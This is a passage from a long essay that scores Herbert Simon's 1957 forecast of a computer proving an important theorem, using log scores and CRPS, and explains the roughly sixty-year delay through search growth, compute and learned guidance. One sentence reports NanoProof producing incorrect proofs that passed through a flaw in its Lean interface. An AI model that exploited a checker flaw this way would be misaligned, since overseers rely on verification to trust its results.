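The yes-or-no score is the same whether the theorem came in 1968, in 2026 or never. A score that distinguishes these cases needs a probability of success by each possible date. Simon supplied at most one of these, the probability of success by 1967, so the rest have to be assumed.

A simple one is that the event has the same chance of happening each year until it happens. The waiting time then has an exponential distribution. With t in years from the talk, the probability that the event has happened by time t is

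F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ is the yearly rate, and the average waiting time is 1/λ. The density, which measures how much probability the forecast puts near a particular date, is

f(t) = λe^(−λt)

If the chance of success within ten years is 90%, then e^(−10λ) = 0.1, which makes λ about 0.230 and the average wait 4.3 years. The chance of no success falls by nine tenths every decade, to 10% after ten years, 1% after twenty, and about one in seven million after 68.5.

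The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the density at the date on which the event happened:

log score = ln f(t) = ln λ − λt

A higher score is better. For the 90% forecast, the score is ln 0.230 − 0.230 × 68.5 = −1.47 − 15.77, or about −17.2. Gneiting and Raftery trace the rule to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, who made his own forecast of a useful artificial brain in 1959.

The score uses a logarithm so that forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. If the score were just the probability given to the actual outcome, someone who thought an event 60% likely would expect to score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 by saying 60%, but 0.6 by saying 100%. With the logarithm, saying 100% risks a score of minus infinity.

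Three other forecasts from 1957 make useful comparisons. None of them is historical.

- Somebody less confident than Simon might have given a 60% chance of success within ten years. This makes λ about 0.0916 and the score −2.39 − 6.28, or about −8.7.
- Somebody might have expected an average wait of 50 years. This makes λ 0.02 and the score −3.91 − 1.37, or about −5.3. The same person would have given Simon's ten years an 18% chance.
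- A sceptic might have been 99% sure that no computer would ever do it, and spread the last 1% along the 50-year curve. The density is then a hundredth of the previous one, which lowers the score by ln 100, or 4.6, to about −9.9.

The 50-year forecast scored almost as well as any exponential curve could. The best such curve has an average wait equal to the actual wait of 68.5 years. It scores −5.2 and gives a 14% chance of success by 1967.

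Differences between log scores are easier to interpret than the scores themselves. The 50-year forecast scores 12.0 higher than the 90% forecast because it put about e^12.0, or roughly 156,000, times as much probability near the actual date. The sceptic put about 1,600 times as much there as the 90% forecast did, despite being almost certain that the date would never come. The choice of units doesn't affect these comparisons, since measuring time in days would lower every score by 5.9.

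### Counting how far off the date was

The log score looks only at the density near the actual date. Whether the rest of the probability lay a year away or sixty years away makes no difference. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does take distance into account. It treats every possible date as a deadline, works out the Brier penalty for the claim "it will have happened by then", and adds up the penalties over time. With the event at time t, the formula is

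CRPS = ∫₀ᵗ F(s)² ds + ∫ₜ^∞ (1 − F(s))² ds

The first integral penalizes any probability given to success by deadlines before the event, and the second penalizes any probability still given to failure by deadlines after it. The result is in years, and lower is better.

For the 90% forecast, the Brier penalty is 0.81 at the original deadline in 1967. It reaches 0.98 by 1977 and stays very close to 1 until May 2026, when it drops to almost nothing. The total is therefore nearly the whole 68.5 years, less what the forecaster saved by not being fully confident at the start. For an exponential curve with an average wait of m years, the integrals simplify to

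CRPS = t − 1.5m + 2m × e^(−t/m)

With m = 4.34, this is 68.5 − 6.5 + 0.0 = 62.0 years. With m = 50, it is 68.5 − 75 + 25.4 = 18.9 years.

| Forecast made in 1957 | Chance of success by 1967 | Brier penalty in 1967 | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS in years (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% within ten years | 90% | 0.81 | −17.2 | 62.0 |
| 60% within ten years | 60% | 0.36 | −8.7 | 52.2 |
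| Average wait of 50 years | 18% | 0.03 | −5.3 | 18.9 |
| 99% "never", the rest on the 50-year curve | 0.2% | 0.00 | −9.9 | Infinite |

The sceptic's CRPS is infinite. The theorem exists, but the sceptic's curve still shows a chance of 1% or less that it does, which adds about 0.98 to the score every year from now on, forever.

The CRPS of a single date with no spread is the distance between that date and the event. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the rule partly because this allows a fair comparison between people who name a date and people who give probabilities. Someone who had named 14 November 1967 would have scored 58.5 years, which is the lag. The 90% curve scores slightly worse because it puts half of its probability in the first three years.

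Statisticians disagree about whether a forecast should get credit for coming close. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo's view, from 1979, that only the probability near the true value should matter when judging a scientist's conclusions. Atmospheric scientists have argued for rules that do give credit for closeness. The choice makes a big difference for forecasts that miss completely. Suppose one person was certain that the theorem would come between 1957 and 1967, and another that it would come between 2007 and 2017, with each spreading the probability evenly. Both gave 2026 no chance, so both have a log score of minus infinity, but their CRPS figures are 61.8 and 11.8 years. Bernardo's argument makes sense for a scientist estimating a constant, but the second forecast was more useful for someone planning a career or a research budget around a date.

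### How much the assumed curve matters

The figure of −17.2 is less precise than it looks, because most of it comes from a part of the curve that Simon never described. He predicted what would happen within ten years but didn't say what to expect if it did not. An exponential curve implies that a forecaster who gave the first decade a 90% chance would give the second decade 90% too if the first passed without success, but few people would stay that confident.

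A more reasonable forecaster might have reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that the problem was much harder than it looked and spread it along a 50-year curve starting in 1967. The density in May 2026 would then be 0.1 × 0.02 × e^(−58.5/50), or about 0.0006, and the log score would be −7.4. That is better than the score of the forecaster who gave only 60% and used the plain exponential curve. The two versions of the 90% forecast give the same probability of success by 1967, but their scores differ by almost ten points.

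The CRPS is much less sensitive to the tail. If the same forecaster had spread the 90% evenly over the first decade, the CRPS would be 54.6 years instead of 62.0. In both versions, the forecaster gave at least a 90% probability that the event had already happened throughout the nearly sixty years before it did.

The forecast can also be scored without inventing a curve. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, by Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), describes the standard rule for a forecast that gives one percentile. If Simon was 90% sure of success within ten years, then ten years was his 90th percentile. The penalty is 0.9 for each year the event came after that, or 0.1 for each year it came before. The penalty is smaller for an early event because someone who names a 90th percentile expects the event to come before it nine times out of ten.

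Simon's penalty under this rule is 0.9 × 58.5, or about 52.7. The 90th percentile of the 50-year curve is 115 years after the talk, so that forecaster's penalty is 0.1 × 46.6, or about 4.7. This rule is probably the fairest for a forecast of the form "within ten years", since it uses only the deadline and one assumed probability, here 90%. Someone who thinks Simon meant 60% would score ten years as a 60th percentile instead.

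If the Robbins proof counts as the fulfilling event, all four forecasts get better log scores, but their order stays the same. The wait becomes 39 years, and the 90% forecast improves to a log score of −10.4 and a CRPS of 32.5 years. The log scores improve to −6.0 for the 60% forecast, −4.7 for the 50-year curve and −9.3 for the sceptic. Moving the event from May to November 2026, when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, changes each log score by about 0.1 or less.

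### The date of the evaluation

All these scores assume that the event has happened. Before May 2026, anyone who did not accept the Robbins proof could only have recorded that the event had not happened yet. Statisticians call such data right-censored. It is common in medicine, where a study often ends while some patients are still alive.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, by Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), explains how to handle this. In both the forecast and the data, you merge all dates after the cut-off into a single outcome, "not yet". If the event has not happened by the cut-off, the log score is the logarithm of the forecast probability of "not yet". If it has happened, you calculate the log score as before. For the CRPS, you stop adding up penalties at the cut-off.

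Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology needed such methods for flood forecasts. Their forecasts cover seven days, and more than 81% of the time the river stayed below the lowest flood level for that whole period. They point out that the same approach works for forecasts that give some probability to "never", which would otherwise have an infinite CRPS.

The table below applies three cut-offs to the 1957 forecasts. It also includes someone who was certain that a computer would never discover and prove an important theorem.

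| Forecast | Log score, Nov 1967 | Log score, end of 2025 | Log score, end of 2026 | CRPS, Nov 1967 | CRPS, end of 2025 | CRPS, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% within ten years | −2.3 | −15.7 | −17.2 | 4.3 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| 60% within ten years | −0.9 | −6.2 | −8.7 | 1.5 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Average wait of 50 years | −0.2 | −1.4 | −5.3 | 0.1 | 17.1 | 17.3 |
| 99% "never" | 0.0 | 0.0 | −9.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
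| Certain "never" | 0 | 0 | Minus infinity | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The log scores can be compared within a column but not across a row, because the scores for 2026 use a probability density and the earlier ones use a probability.

At the end of 2025, both sceptics' forecasts looked very good. A year later, the moderate sceptic ranks behind the 60% forecast on the log score, and the certain sceptic ranks last. But on the CRPS, both are still far ahead of everyone else. The certain sceptic's forecast of "never" was wrong for only the 225 days between 20 May and 31 December 2026, so its penalty is 0.6 years, compared with 62 years for the 90% forecast.

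That lead shrinks by one year every year. If the cut-off keeps moving forward, the certain sceptic will fall behind the 50-year forecast in 2044, the 60% forecast in 2078 and the 90% forecast in 2088. Objecting that "never" should not outscore Simon until 2088, after a computer has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is an objection to the cut-off.

According to Taggart and colleagues, a score with a cut-off measures how useful a forecast was for decisions that depended on dates up to the cut-off, and has no bearing on decisions about later dates. In 1957, the sceptic would have been a very good guide to whether to plan for mathematical discoveries by computer at any time before 2026, but a very bad guide to whether such discoveries were possible at all.

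Even between two imperfect forecasters, the cut-off can determine which one scores better. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that failed at random times and compared several imaginary forecasters. One had good information but predicted failures too late, while another had less information but used it correctly. The first had the better (lower) average score with a cut-off at six months, 0.380 against 0.440, but the second did better with a cut-off at twelve months, 0.920 against 0.943.

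The same experiment shows that scoring only the events that have already happened can reward the wrong forecaster. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When the researchers scored only those cases, the best-informed forecaster, whose probabilities were exactly right, had an average CRPS of 0.315. A forecaster with the same information who consistently predicted failures too early had 0.237, and lower scores are better. Restricting the sample to early failures favours anyone who expects failures to come early. When the researchers included all the products and used a proper cut-off at six months, the best-informed forecaster scored better, with 0.232 against 0.275.

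People who collect old predictions about computers can easily make the mistake of listing only the forecasts that have come true. Such a list leaves out events that haven't happened yet, so it favours forecasters who thought everything would happen soon.

Choosing a cut-off because the event has just happened has the opposite effect. When cut-offs vary, the method of Jonkers and colleagues requires that the cut-off carry no extra information about when the event occurs. Interest in the 1957 forecast surged in 2026 because computers had begun to prove important theorems, so anyone who scores it that year is likely to pick a cut-off soon after the event. A forecast of "never" will then always look nearly right, because its penalty is the time between the event and the cut-off. Committing in 1957 to scoring the forecast in 2057 would have avoided the problem. For the 50-year forecast and the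 two more confident ones, the simplest solution is to use no cut-off, because their CRPS is finite without one.

### Forecasts without a date

Many predictions from the same period cannot be scored this way. For example, Boehm wrote in Fortune (1958) that a computer might "someday" prove a brand-new theorem. A Brier score requires a deadline, and a log score or CRPS requires a probability for every date, but "someday" sets no deadline and fits almost any such probabilities.

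Suppose Boehm had been sure of the event and had meant an exponential curve. If we apply his forecast to the unit distance disproof and count from the same day, an average wait of 4.3 years gives the same scores as the 90% forecast, −17.2 and 62.0 years. An average of 68.5 years gives −5.2 and 16.1 years, better than any forecast in the tables, and an average of 1,000 years gives −7.0 and 436 years. The article gives no basis for choosing among these averages. Since Boehm did not require the theorem to be important, SAM's lemma arguably fulfilled his prediction in January 1967, less than nine years after he made it.

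Even this overstates his precision, since he wrote only that the event seemed possible, which no amount of waiting could have disproved.

Simon's talk also contained an undated prediction. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he expected that "in a visible future" computers would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The post described the world as still "some distance" from that future. That assessment was reasonable, but it could not show that the prediction had failed, because Simon had set no deadline.

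Undated predictions of failure are just as hard to grade. Beeson, writing no earlier than December 2002, judged that a five-hundred-page computer proof of a famous open question was "not imminent". The Riemann proof was far longer than that, and it arrived more than twenty years after the earliest date he could have been writing. He was right if "imminent" means within five or ten years, but wrong if it means within a working lifetime.

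A forecaster can avoid this without drawing a whole curve. In 1959, Good gave a central estimate and a range for his guess about a useful artificial brain. A scorer would still have to assume how likely he thought the range was, but would have to invent much less than for "someday", or even for Simon's "within ten years".

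## Why it took about sixty years longer than predicted

Simon never set out his reasons step by step, but the talk and the papers on the Logic Theorist suggest an argument with four premises:

- Finding a proof is a selective search among possibilities.
- The Logic Theorist shows that a computer can search in this way.
- The rules of thumb that make a search selective are few enough for people to write down.
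- Research will continue at its present speed.

If all this is true, a program that proves important theorems is just a bigger Logic Theorist, and ten years looks like plenty of time to write one.

In the talk, Simon based his predictions partly on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", as the extracts in Conversable Economist show. He and his colleagues had written the Logic Theorist's rules of thumb by hand. His forecast makes little sense unless somebody could do the same for harder mathematics by 1967, though he did not say that people could write down all the rules.

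### How quickly a search grows

Suppose a program has ten options at each step of a proof. There are 100 paths of two steps, 1,000 of three steps and 10²⁰ of twenty steps. If only one of the twenty-step paths proves the theorem, a program that chooses blindly has to try about half of them on average.

Ten options per step is a realistic figure for the Logic Theorist. The program proved theorem 2.12 in one step and about ten seconds when it had all the earlier theorems, but needed three steps and fifteen minutes when it had only the axioms and theorem 2.03. The two extra steps made the search 90 times as long, a factor of about 9.5 per step. At that rate, a six-step proof would have taken nine days and a ten-step proof about 200 years.

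This rough estimate comes from a single theorem, and the program's memory held different theorems in the two runs. But Newell and colleagues saw the same pattern in their main experiment, where time rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each additional step. They had published *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* almost nine months before the talk, so Simon already had the figures for this calculation.

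### Faster machines or better guidance

The Logic Theorist ran on JOHNNIAC, a RAND computer that carried out about 15,000 operations a second. Its main memory held 4,096 words of 40 bits each, and a slower magnetic drum held another 9,216. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) gives a top speed of 918 trillion operations a second for one of the Google chips used for AlphaProof. That is about 61 billion times as fast, although the two machines perform different kinds of operations and the chip rarely reaches its top speed.

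With ten options per step, a machine has to be ten times as fast to search one step deeper in the same time. The Google chip in 2024 was 61 billion times as fast as JOHNNIAC in 1957, which adds just under eleven steps. Speed doubled about every 1.9 years on average between the two. Ten years at that rate would have made computers about 40 times as fast by the deadline, enough for only 1.6 more steps.

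Reducing the number of options helps much more. The table shows how long it would take to try every twenty-step path, assuming, very generously, that a machine can try a whole path in one operation.

| Options per step | Twenty-step paths | JOHNNIAC | One AlphaProof chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 210 million years | 30 hours |
| 5 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 200 years | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 2.7 days | 4 millionths of a second |
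| 2 | 1 million | 70 seconds | A billionth of a second |

Cutting the options at each step from ten to five speeds up the search for a twenty-step proof about as much as making the computer a million times faster. For a forty-step proof, the equivalent is a computer about a trillion times faster.

Taking larger steps also shrinks the search. In Lean, a single tactic can be a small program that does a page of algebra. If ten large steps replace twenty small ones, with ten options still available at each step, the number of paths falls from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁰.

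AlphaProof's results fit this arithmetic. Giving the trained system 360 times as much computing power for search raised the share of past Olympiad problems it solved from 33% to 44%. Training made a bigger difference. Hubert and colleagues report that the final version solved about 30% with 300 rounds of search, while earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more rounds.

But good guidance needs computing power too. Before its first proof, the Logic Theorist took about twenty seconds to compute descriptions of its axioms, which cut the time it needed later by about a third. AlphaProof's guidance is a network of 3 billion numbers. Storing them at one number per word would have taken about 225,000 JOHNNIACs, and even at one operation per number, a single pass would have taken JOHNNIAC more than two days. Faster hardware therefore mattered more for making this kind of guidance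 possible than for searching blindly.

### Rules that nobody could write down

The Logic Theorist's test for similar shape let through about a tenth of the stored theorems, which was selective enough when there were only a few dozen. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains more than 255,000 proofs. If the test let through a tenth of those, there would be about 25,500 options at each step and about 650 million two-step paths.

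Extra theorems sometimes slowed the Logic Theorist down. It took about 15 minutes to prove theorem 2.48 with only the axioms and theorem 2.16, but about 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems, because it explored so many dead ends. A program that uses a large body of mathematics needs a way to ignore what is irrelevant, and the hand-written rules filtered out too little.

The Logic Theorist was also weak evidence about the rest of mathematics, because it worked in propositional logic, which is unusually easy to mechanize. A truth table can settle any statement of propositional logic, but Beeson recounts how Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can settle every mathematical question. Computers can still prove important theorems despite this limitation, as people do.

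AlphaProof's developers trained a neural network instead of trying to write the missing rules themselves. The network first made about 50 passes through roughly 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then learned from human proofs in Lean, and finally from its own attempts. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof's training and testing took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have taken JOHNNIAC 50 trillion years. Running nonstop from the talk to the deadline, JOHNNIAC would have done about as much work as one modern chip does in five thousandths of a second.

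AlphaProof may have used far more computing than necessary. Kripner and Straka's NanoProof has a similar design but used about 1/63,000 as much. Training and testing it took about three days, using four graphics processors at a time. It is much weaker, solving 50.8% of a standard set of competition problems with sixteen attempts at each, while AlphaProof solved 96.3% on its smallest budget. JOHNNIAC would still have needed 800 million years to do the computing for NanoProof.

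If speed had doubled every 1.9 years throughout, by about 2013 a single machine could have done NanoProof's computing within a year. A hundred machines working together could have done it about twelve years earlier. This assumes that researchers already had today's methods and data, and the resulting system would still have been too weak for research. So if important theorems required learned guidance of this kind, slow hardware alone accounts for several decades of the lag. EQP proved a theorem without learned guidance in 1996, but that theorem's importance is borderline.

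Research also slowed after its fast start. The Logic Theorist went from an idea worked out by hand to a running program in about a year, but the Robbins proof came four decades later. Computers kept getting faster, but proof search improved much more slowly because each additional step multiplied the work.

### Simon's explanation and Colton's

Simon had a different explanation for the delay, telling Colton that research on theorem proving had gone astray by largely replacing heuristics with complete methods. A complete method will eventually find a proof if one exists, but the search can take a very long time. Colton thought Simon had a point, because complete methods do poorly on hard theorems, where the number of possibilities grows very quickly. He also thought the criticism was a little unfair, since some theorem provers did use heuristics.

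The record before 2023 gives Simon's explanation only limited support. The closest thing to a success was the Robbins proof, which came from a long systematic search of the kind he disliked. Researchers had also tried treating mathematical discovery as heuristic search, for example in a program called AM, but Colton left AM out of his survey, which covered only programs that had added to mathematics. More work on heuristics might have helped, but it is hard to see how hand-written ones could have met the 1967 deadline.

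Colton offered several other explanations:

- Theorem provers had found more use in checking hardware, software and safety-critical systems, where a proof has to be formal and complete.
- Many mathematicians believed that they already had all the computer tools they wanted. Even Padmanabhan, who often used the theorem prover Otter, never ran it himself. He sent theorems to its author, McCune, who adjusted the settings, ran the program and emailed back the proofs.
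- The forecast assumed that the computer would work on its own. In practice, the user usually knew the result at least roughly before turning to the computer. Colton thought that this was perhaps the major reason.
- Few researchers worked on programs that invent concepts and make conjectures. Most of these programs were isolated projects, and nearly all had ended by 2002.

The lack of interest among mathematicians looks more important now than it did then. Mathlib exists because people later made the effort to write mathematics in Lean, and AlphaProof learned from their proofs. Colton's point about computers working on their own is less convincing as a cause of the delay, because it explains why many computer-assisted results did not count towards the forecast but not why computers failed to do more by themselves.

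The shortage of programs that make conjectures may help explain why no computer has clearly both come up with an important statement and proved it. It cannot explain why existing conjectures, such as the unit distance conjecture, took so long to settle. Colton did not list a shortage of computing power or training data among the causes, though both resources now look essential.

### What could people have foreseen in 1957?

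Unlike the Logic Theorist, later systems had automatic checking on a huge scale, far more computing power, learned guidance, and a large body of mathematical text to learn from.

Simon foresaw automatic checking, telling his audience that "a simple algorithm could be devised" to verify proofs. He was right in principle, but checking becomes harder when a program learns to produce whatever the checker accepts. During its development, NanoProof found 12 incorrect proofs that passed because of a flaw in the software connecting it to Lean. Lean rejects such proofs when it checks them directly.

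It was also easy to predict that computers would get faster, but Simon overlooked how little even a large increase in speed would add to the length of the proofs a program could find. He could have discovered this from the Logic Theorist's running times.

Learned guidance was partly foreseeable. Simon said in the talk that people already knew how to program computers to learn, and he mentioned a program that had learned to recognise letters. The Logic Theorist stored each theorem it proved for later use, but Newell and colleagues acknowledged that it had only a few learning mechanisms and formed no new concepts. Somebody in 1957 could well have proposed that a program should learn its rules of thumb from practice, but it would have been much harder to guess that this might take tens of millions of practice problems.

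The large body of text was probably the hardest to foresee. JOHNNIAC's memory and drum together could hold about 66,000 characters, or roughly forty pages. Almost all mathematics was on paper, and nobody had a reason to type it into a computer. The text that AlphaProof learned from exists largely because people spent decades writing and publishing on computers for other purposes.

Simon and Newell had enough information in 1957 to see that ten years was very optimistic, especially since the theorem had to be important. But nobody could have worked out then that the wait would last until 2026.

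### Was the forecast right for the right reasons?

Modern systems still generate candidates and test them, as the Logic Theorist did, and the resemblance can be quite close. Both the Logic Theorist and AlphaProof start from the statement to be proved and replace it with simpler goals. When the Logic Theorist needed to prove only one of several goals, it could take up the simple ones first. AlphaProof likewise favours the tactic that seems to leave the fewest steps. Claude's work on the zeros of the zeta function followed the same generate-and-test pattern on a larger scale, with some agents proposing ideas and others checking them.

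Newell and AlphaProof's developers also share an intellectual source in George Pólya, the mathematician who wrote *How to Solve It*. Pólya taught problem solving through heuristics, such as trying a simpler version of the problem first. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, recount that Newell took every class Pólya taught while he was a physics student. Hubert and colleagues credit the same idea for AlphaProof's practice on variants of a hard problem. They gave Gemini examples from a set of 791 problem-and-variant pairs to show it how to simplify a problem, generalize it or look for an analogy.

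Newell and Simon claimed that a search succeeds by being selective. AlphaProof's results support that claim, since better guidance helped far more than a longer search. The claim is more specific than "generate and test", which could be considered too broad to deserve much credit because it also describes trying every possible proof in order.

Another objection is that many of the strongest provers are now language models that write out long proofs as text instead of searching one small step at a time. Kripner and Straka report that two of these, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover, solved 88.1% and 99.6% of a set of competition problems, while NanoProof solved 50.8%. These systems still produce candidates for Lean to test, but the candidates are much larger. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether step-by-step search with small models could compete with the same computing power.

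The case against the forecast's reasoning is that Newell and Simon expected selectivity to come from human-like heuristics, whereas modern systems get it from training on an enormous scale. When they built the Logic Theorist with Shaw, all three firmly believed that a workable program "could be constructed only if it used many of the processes that humans use". They attributed its success to those processes and not to the "brute force" of a fast computer. The developers of modern systems did not derive their guidance from a theory of how people think. Beeson, writing about earlier theorem provers, compared machines doing mathematics to submarines swimming, with more power than a fish but less grace.

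Language models still pick up human methods from the text they are trained on, even though nobody programs those methods in. Some systems also keep hand-written rules. NanoProof, for instance, rejects steps that lead back to a goal already being proved, and in one typical run this rule eliminated 18% of otherwise valid steps. Human mathematicians, too, learn much of their judgement from practice and would struggle to write it down as rules. Learned guidance may therefore resemble human thinking more than the Logic Theorist's rules did, even though it owes little to Newell and Simon's theory.

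Simon and Newell were right that selective search could find proofs of important theorems, but they had a bad reason for expecting one within ten years. That date was plausible only if people could soon write the rules to guide the search, and hand-written rules have still not produced such a proof, unless the Robbins theorem counts as important.

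## How much credit a late forecast deserves

Simon thought the 1957 forecast deserved a lot of credit, along with the other three predictions in his talk. In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, emailed him to ask where he had published his prediction about chess. Simon gave the reference and added that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons.

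The deadline had passed nearly 31 years earlier, but two recent events supported his case. EQP had proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, and IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov, widely regarded as the best chess player, in May 1997. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was still more than 27 years away.

### Wrong only about the timing

The psychologist Gobet, in *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, recalls Simon saying of his chess forecast that 30 years instead of 10 was a rather small error factor. But 30 years was the delay past the ten-year deadline. Deep Blue won 39.5 years after the talk, so the factor was about four, the figure that *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, a short encyclopedia entry, attributes to Simon himself. The factor for the theorem forecast was nearly seven.

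The psychologist Philip Tetlock often met this defence when he collected forecasts from nearly 300 political experts and later asked them about the ones that had failed. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports that many said they had been wrong only about the timing, and that the event was still coming. Others said that it had almost happened, or that something nobody could have foreseen had prevented it. Experts whose forecasts had failed found such arguments more convincing than did experts whose forecasts had succeeded. This suggests they were protecting their opinions rather than applying a standard they would have accepted beforehand.

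Tetlock's experts also asked for much less extra time. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, most of the "long-term" forecasts in Tetlock's book looked only three to five years ahead.

Computers now prove important theorems, so a person who said in 1970 that Simon was merely early would have been right. But the same person could have made that excuse for all four of his predictions, and at least one still hasn't come true. Nobody in 1970 could have used the excuse to tell which predictions were late and which were wrong.

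The 1957 forecast could be proved wrong only because it had a deadline. Without the deadline, the forecast is that a computer will discover and prove an important theorem at some time, and no number of years without one can refute that. In 1967, Simon could have set a new deadline or named an intermediate milestone, such as a computer producing, by 1977, a proof that a good journal would publish, and missing it would have counted against him.

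I. J. Good kept setting new dates. His central guesses in 1959 and 1962 were both for the late 1970s. By 1970, as Muehlhauser reports, he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates proved wrong, but giving dates that could be checked was better than saying "not yet". Still, moving the date about 16 years later between 1962 and 1970 also suggested that he didn't know when it would happen.

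### The other three predictions

Simon called all four predictions successful, so the other three are relevant to his claim. They are also a useful check on the theorem forecast because he made them on the same evening with the same deadline.

The chess prediction failed in 1967, when the best programs played like amateurs. It was arguable whether it came true in 1997. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, objected that Deep Blue was built to beat one man and would probably have lost in the qualifying rounds of a real championship, and thought Simon would have to wait a few more years. Later programs became far stronger than any human player, so that objection soon stopped mattering. Simon had also made an exception in case the rules barred computers. The championship is still a contest between people, so a very literal reader could say that the prediction never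 failed.

According to Gobet, Deep Blue's victory pleased Simon but also disappointed him, because the machine had won mainly by brute force rather than heuristic search.

The music prediction is difficult to score. Simon predicted that critics would accept a computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value", but he didn't say which critics or how many. He thought computers were already close, since a "competent judge" had told him that the ILLIAC's music was aesthetically interesting, as extracts in Conversable Economist show. No computer had won that recognition from critics by 1967. Thirty years later, an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's program EMI for real Bach. The imitation was remarkable, but the audience's mistake doesn't show that critics thought the music was valuable.

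The prediction about psychology has done worst. Simon expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. He meant this literally. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him saying that programs that simulate human thought are theories in the same sense as the differential equations of physics. Gobet writes that Simon was disappointed in his last years to see his approach lose ground, first to connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units, and then to neuroscience. Even if a generous scorer counts connectionist models, which are also computer programs, they do not make up most theories in psychology.

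| Prediction | By November 1967 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | Failed | A computer beat the best human player in 1997 |
| Important new theorem | Failed | Came true in 2026, if finding the proof is enough |
| Music that critics value | Failed | Depends on which critics count |
| Most psychological theories as programs | Failed | Not fulfilled |

None of Simon's four forecasts came true by the deadline. When he wrote to Rapaport, he could claim that the chess forecast had since come true and, if the Robbins theorem was important enough, the mathematics one too. Calling that "highly successful" was an exaggeration, but wild guesses would usually produce fewer than two such successes in 69 years.

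### What a funder would have gained or lost

Forecasts matter most to people who act on them. Suppose a foundation in 1957 values an important theorem by computer at $10 million on the day it appears, and discounts future benefits by 5% a year. If the theorem comes after ten years, Simon's deadline, it is worth $6.1 million in 1957. If it comes after 68.5 years, the actual wait, it is worth about $350,000. A research programme costing $2 million would therefore look well worth funding to a foundation that trusted Simon's date, but would cost over five times what the theorem turned out to be worth.

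A more patient foundation, discounting by 2% a year, would have valued the theorem at $8.2 million if it arrived on Simon's date and $2.6 million if it arrived on the real one. The programme would then have been just worth its cost, provided it actually led to the theorem.

Research money also buys other things. Muehlhauser describes how AI programs that copied the decisions of human experts became profitable in the 1980s. One that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and DuPont was saving about $10 million a year with a hundred smaller ones. A funder who had supported heuristic programming in general might have been pleased with the results after 25 or 30 years. But neither the 1957 forecast nor the other three predictions mentioned such programs, so it would be odd to credit Simon's forecast for them.

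The ten-year deadline could also have done damage, because a funder who believed it would have had a good reason to stop paying in 1967. Governments did make cuts at about that time. The US government cancelled its funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, the American defence research agency DARPA cut its spending on AI around 1973, and the British government ended support for AI at all but two universities. Historians disagree about how bad this period was, and one of them dates a boom from 1975. There is also no evidence that Simon's predictions in particular caused the cuts.

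Knowing the event without the date would have helped the foundation only a little. It could have paid for things any later system was likely to need, such as faster computers. But it would not have known whether to hire people to write a theorem prover right away or save the money for a later generation of researchers.

### Famous forecasts and forgotten ones

For decades people quoted the 1957 forecast because it had failed so badly, and it interests them now because what it predicted has happened. Either way, they chose it after seeing the outcome, so it is an unreliable guide to how good such forecasts usually are.

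Cautious forecasts seldom become famous. Muehlhauser found that most early publications on AI didn't discuss how fast the field would progress, and he suggests that people who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider did write about it in 1960, but his forecast was so broad that nobody has much reason to mock or celebrate it. He cited an estimate that machines might do important military thinking alone by 1980. That would leave perhaps 15 years in which people and computers worked as partners, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

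Some famous forecasts may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article, which misnamed Alan Turing as "Ronald".

Collections of forecasts have a similar weakness. Muehlhauser examined one with 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Its compilers had links with the last two groups, so they may have included the forecasts that were easiest for them to find.

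One remedy is to compare the 1957 forecast with what other informed people said about the same event at the time. Russell, Boehm and Wang had all written that machines would, or at least might, do this kind of work, so the part of the forecast that came true was not unique to Simon and Newell. They differed from the others in giving a date, which was wrong.

This comparison is a bit harsh on Simon and Newell, because Russell, Boehm and Wang were unusually open to the idea. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gives his impression that educated opinion nearly always underestimates what technology will be able to do, and that few intellectuals in 1955 thought a machine with general intelligence was feasible. Compared with most intellectuals of the time, Simon and Newell showed foresight.

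Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made a less famous suggestion that has also aged well. In a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes, he said that pattern recognition, judgement and insight might need a different type of computer, one whose single parts had no easily described function and only did something recognisable in groups. This describes the neural networks that now find proofs quite well. Shannon named no theorem and no date, so his remark is impossible to score, but it would have given a researcher more guidance on how to proceed than "within ten years" did.

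### How often dated forecasts come true

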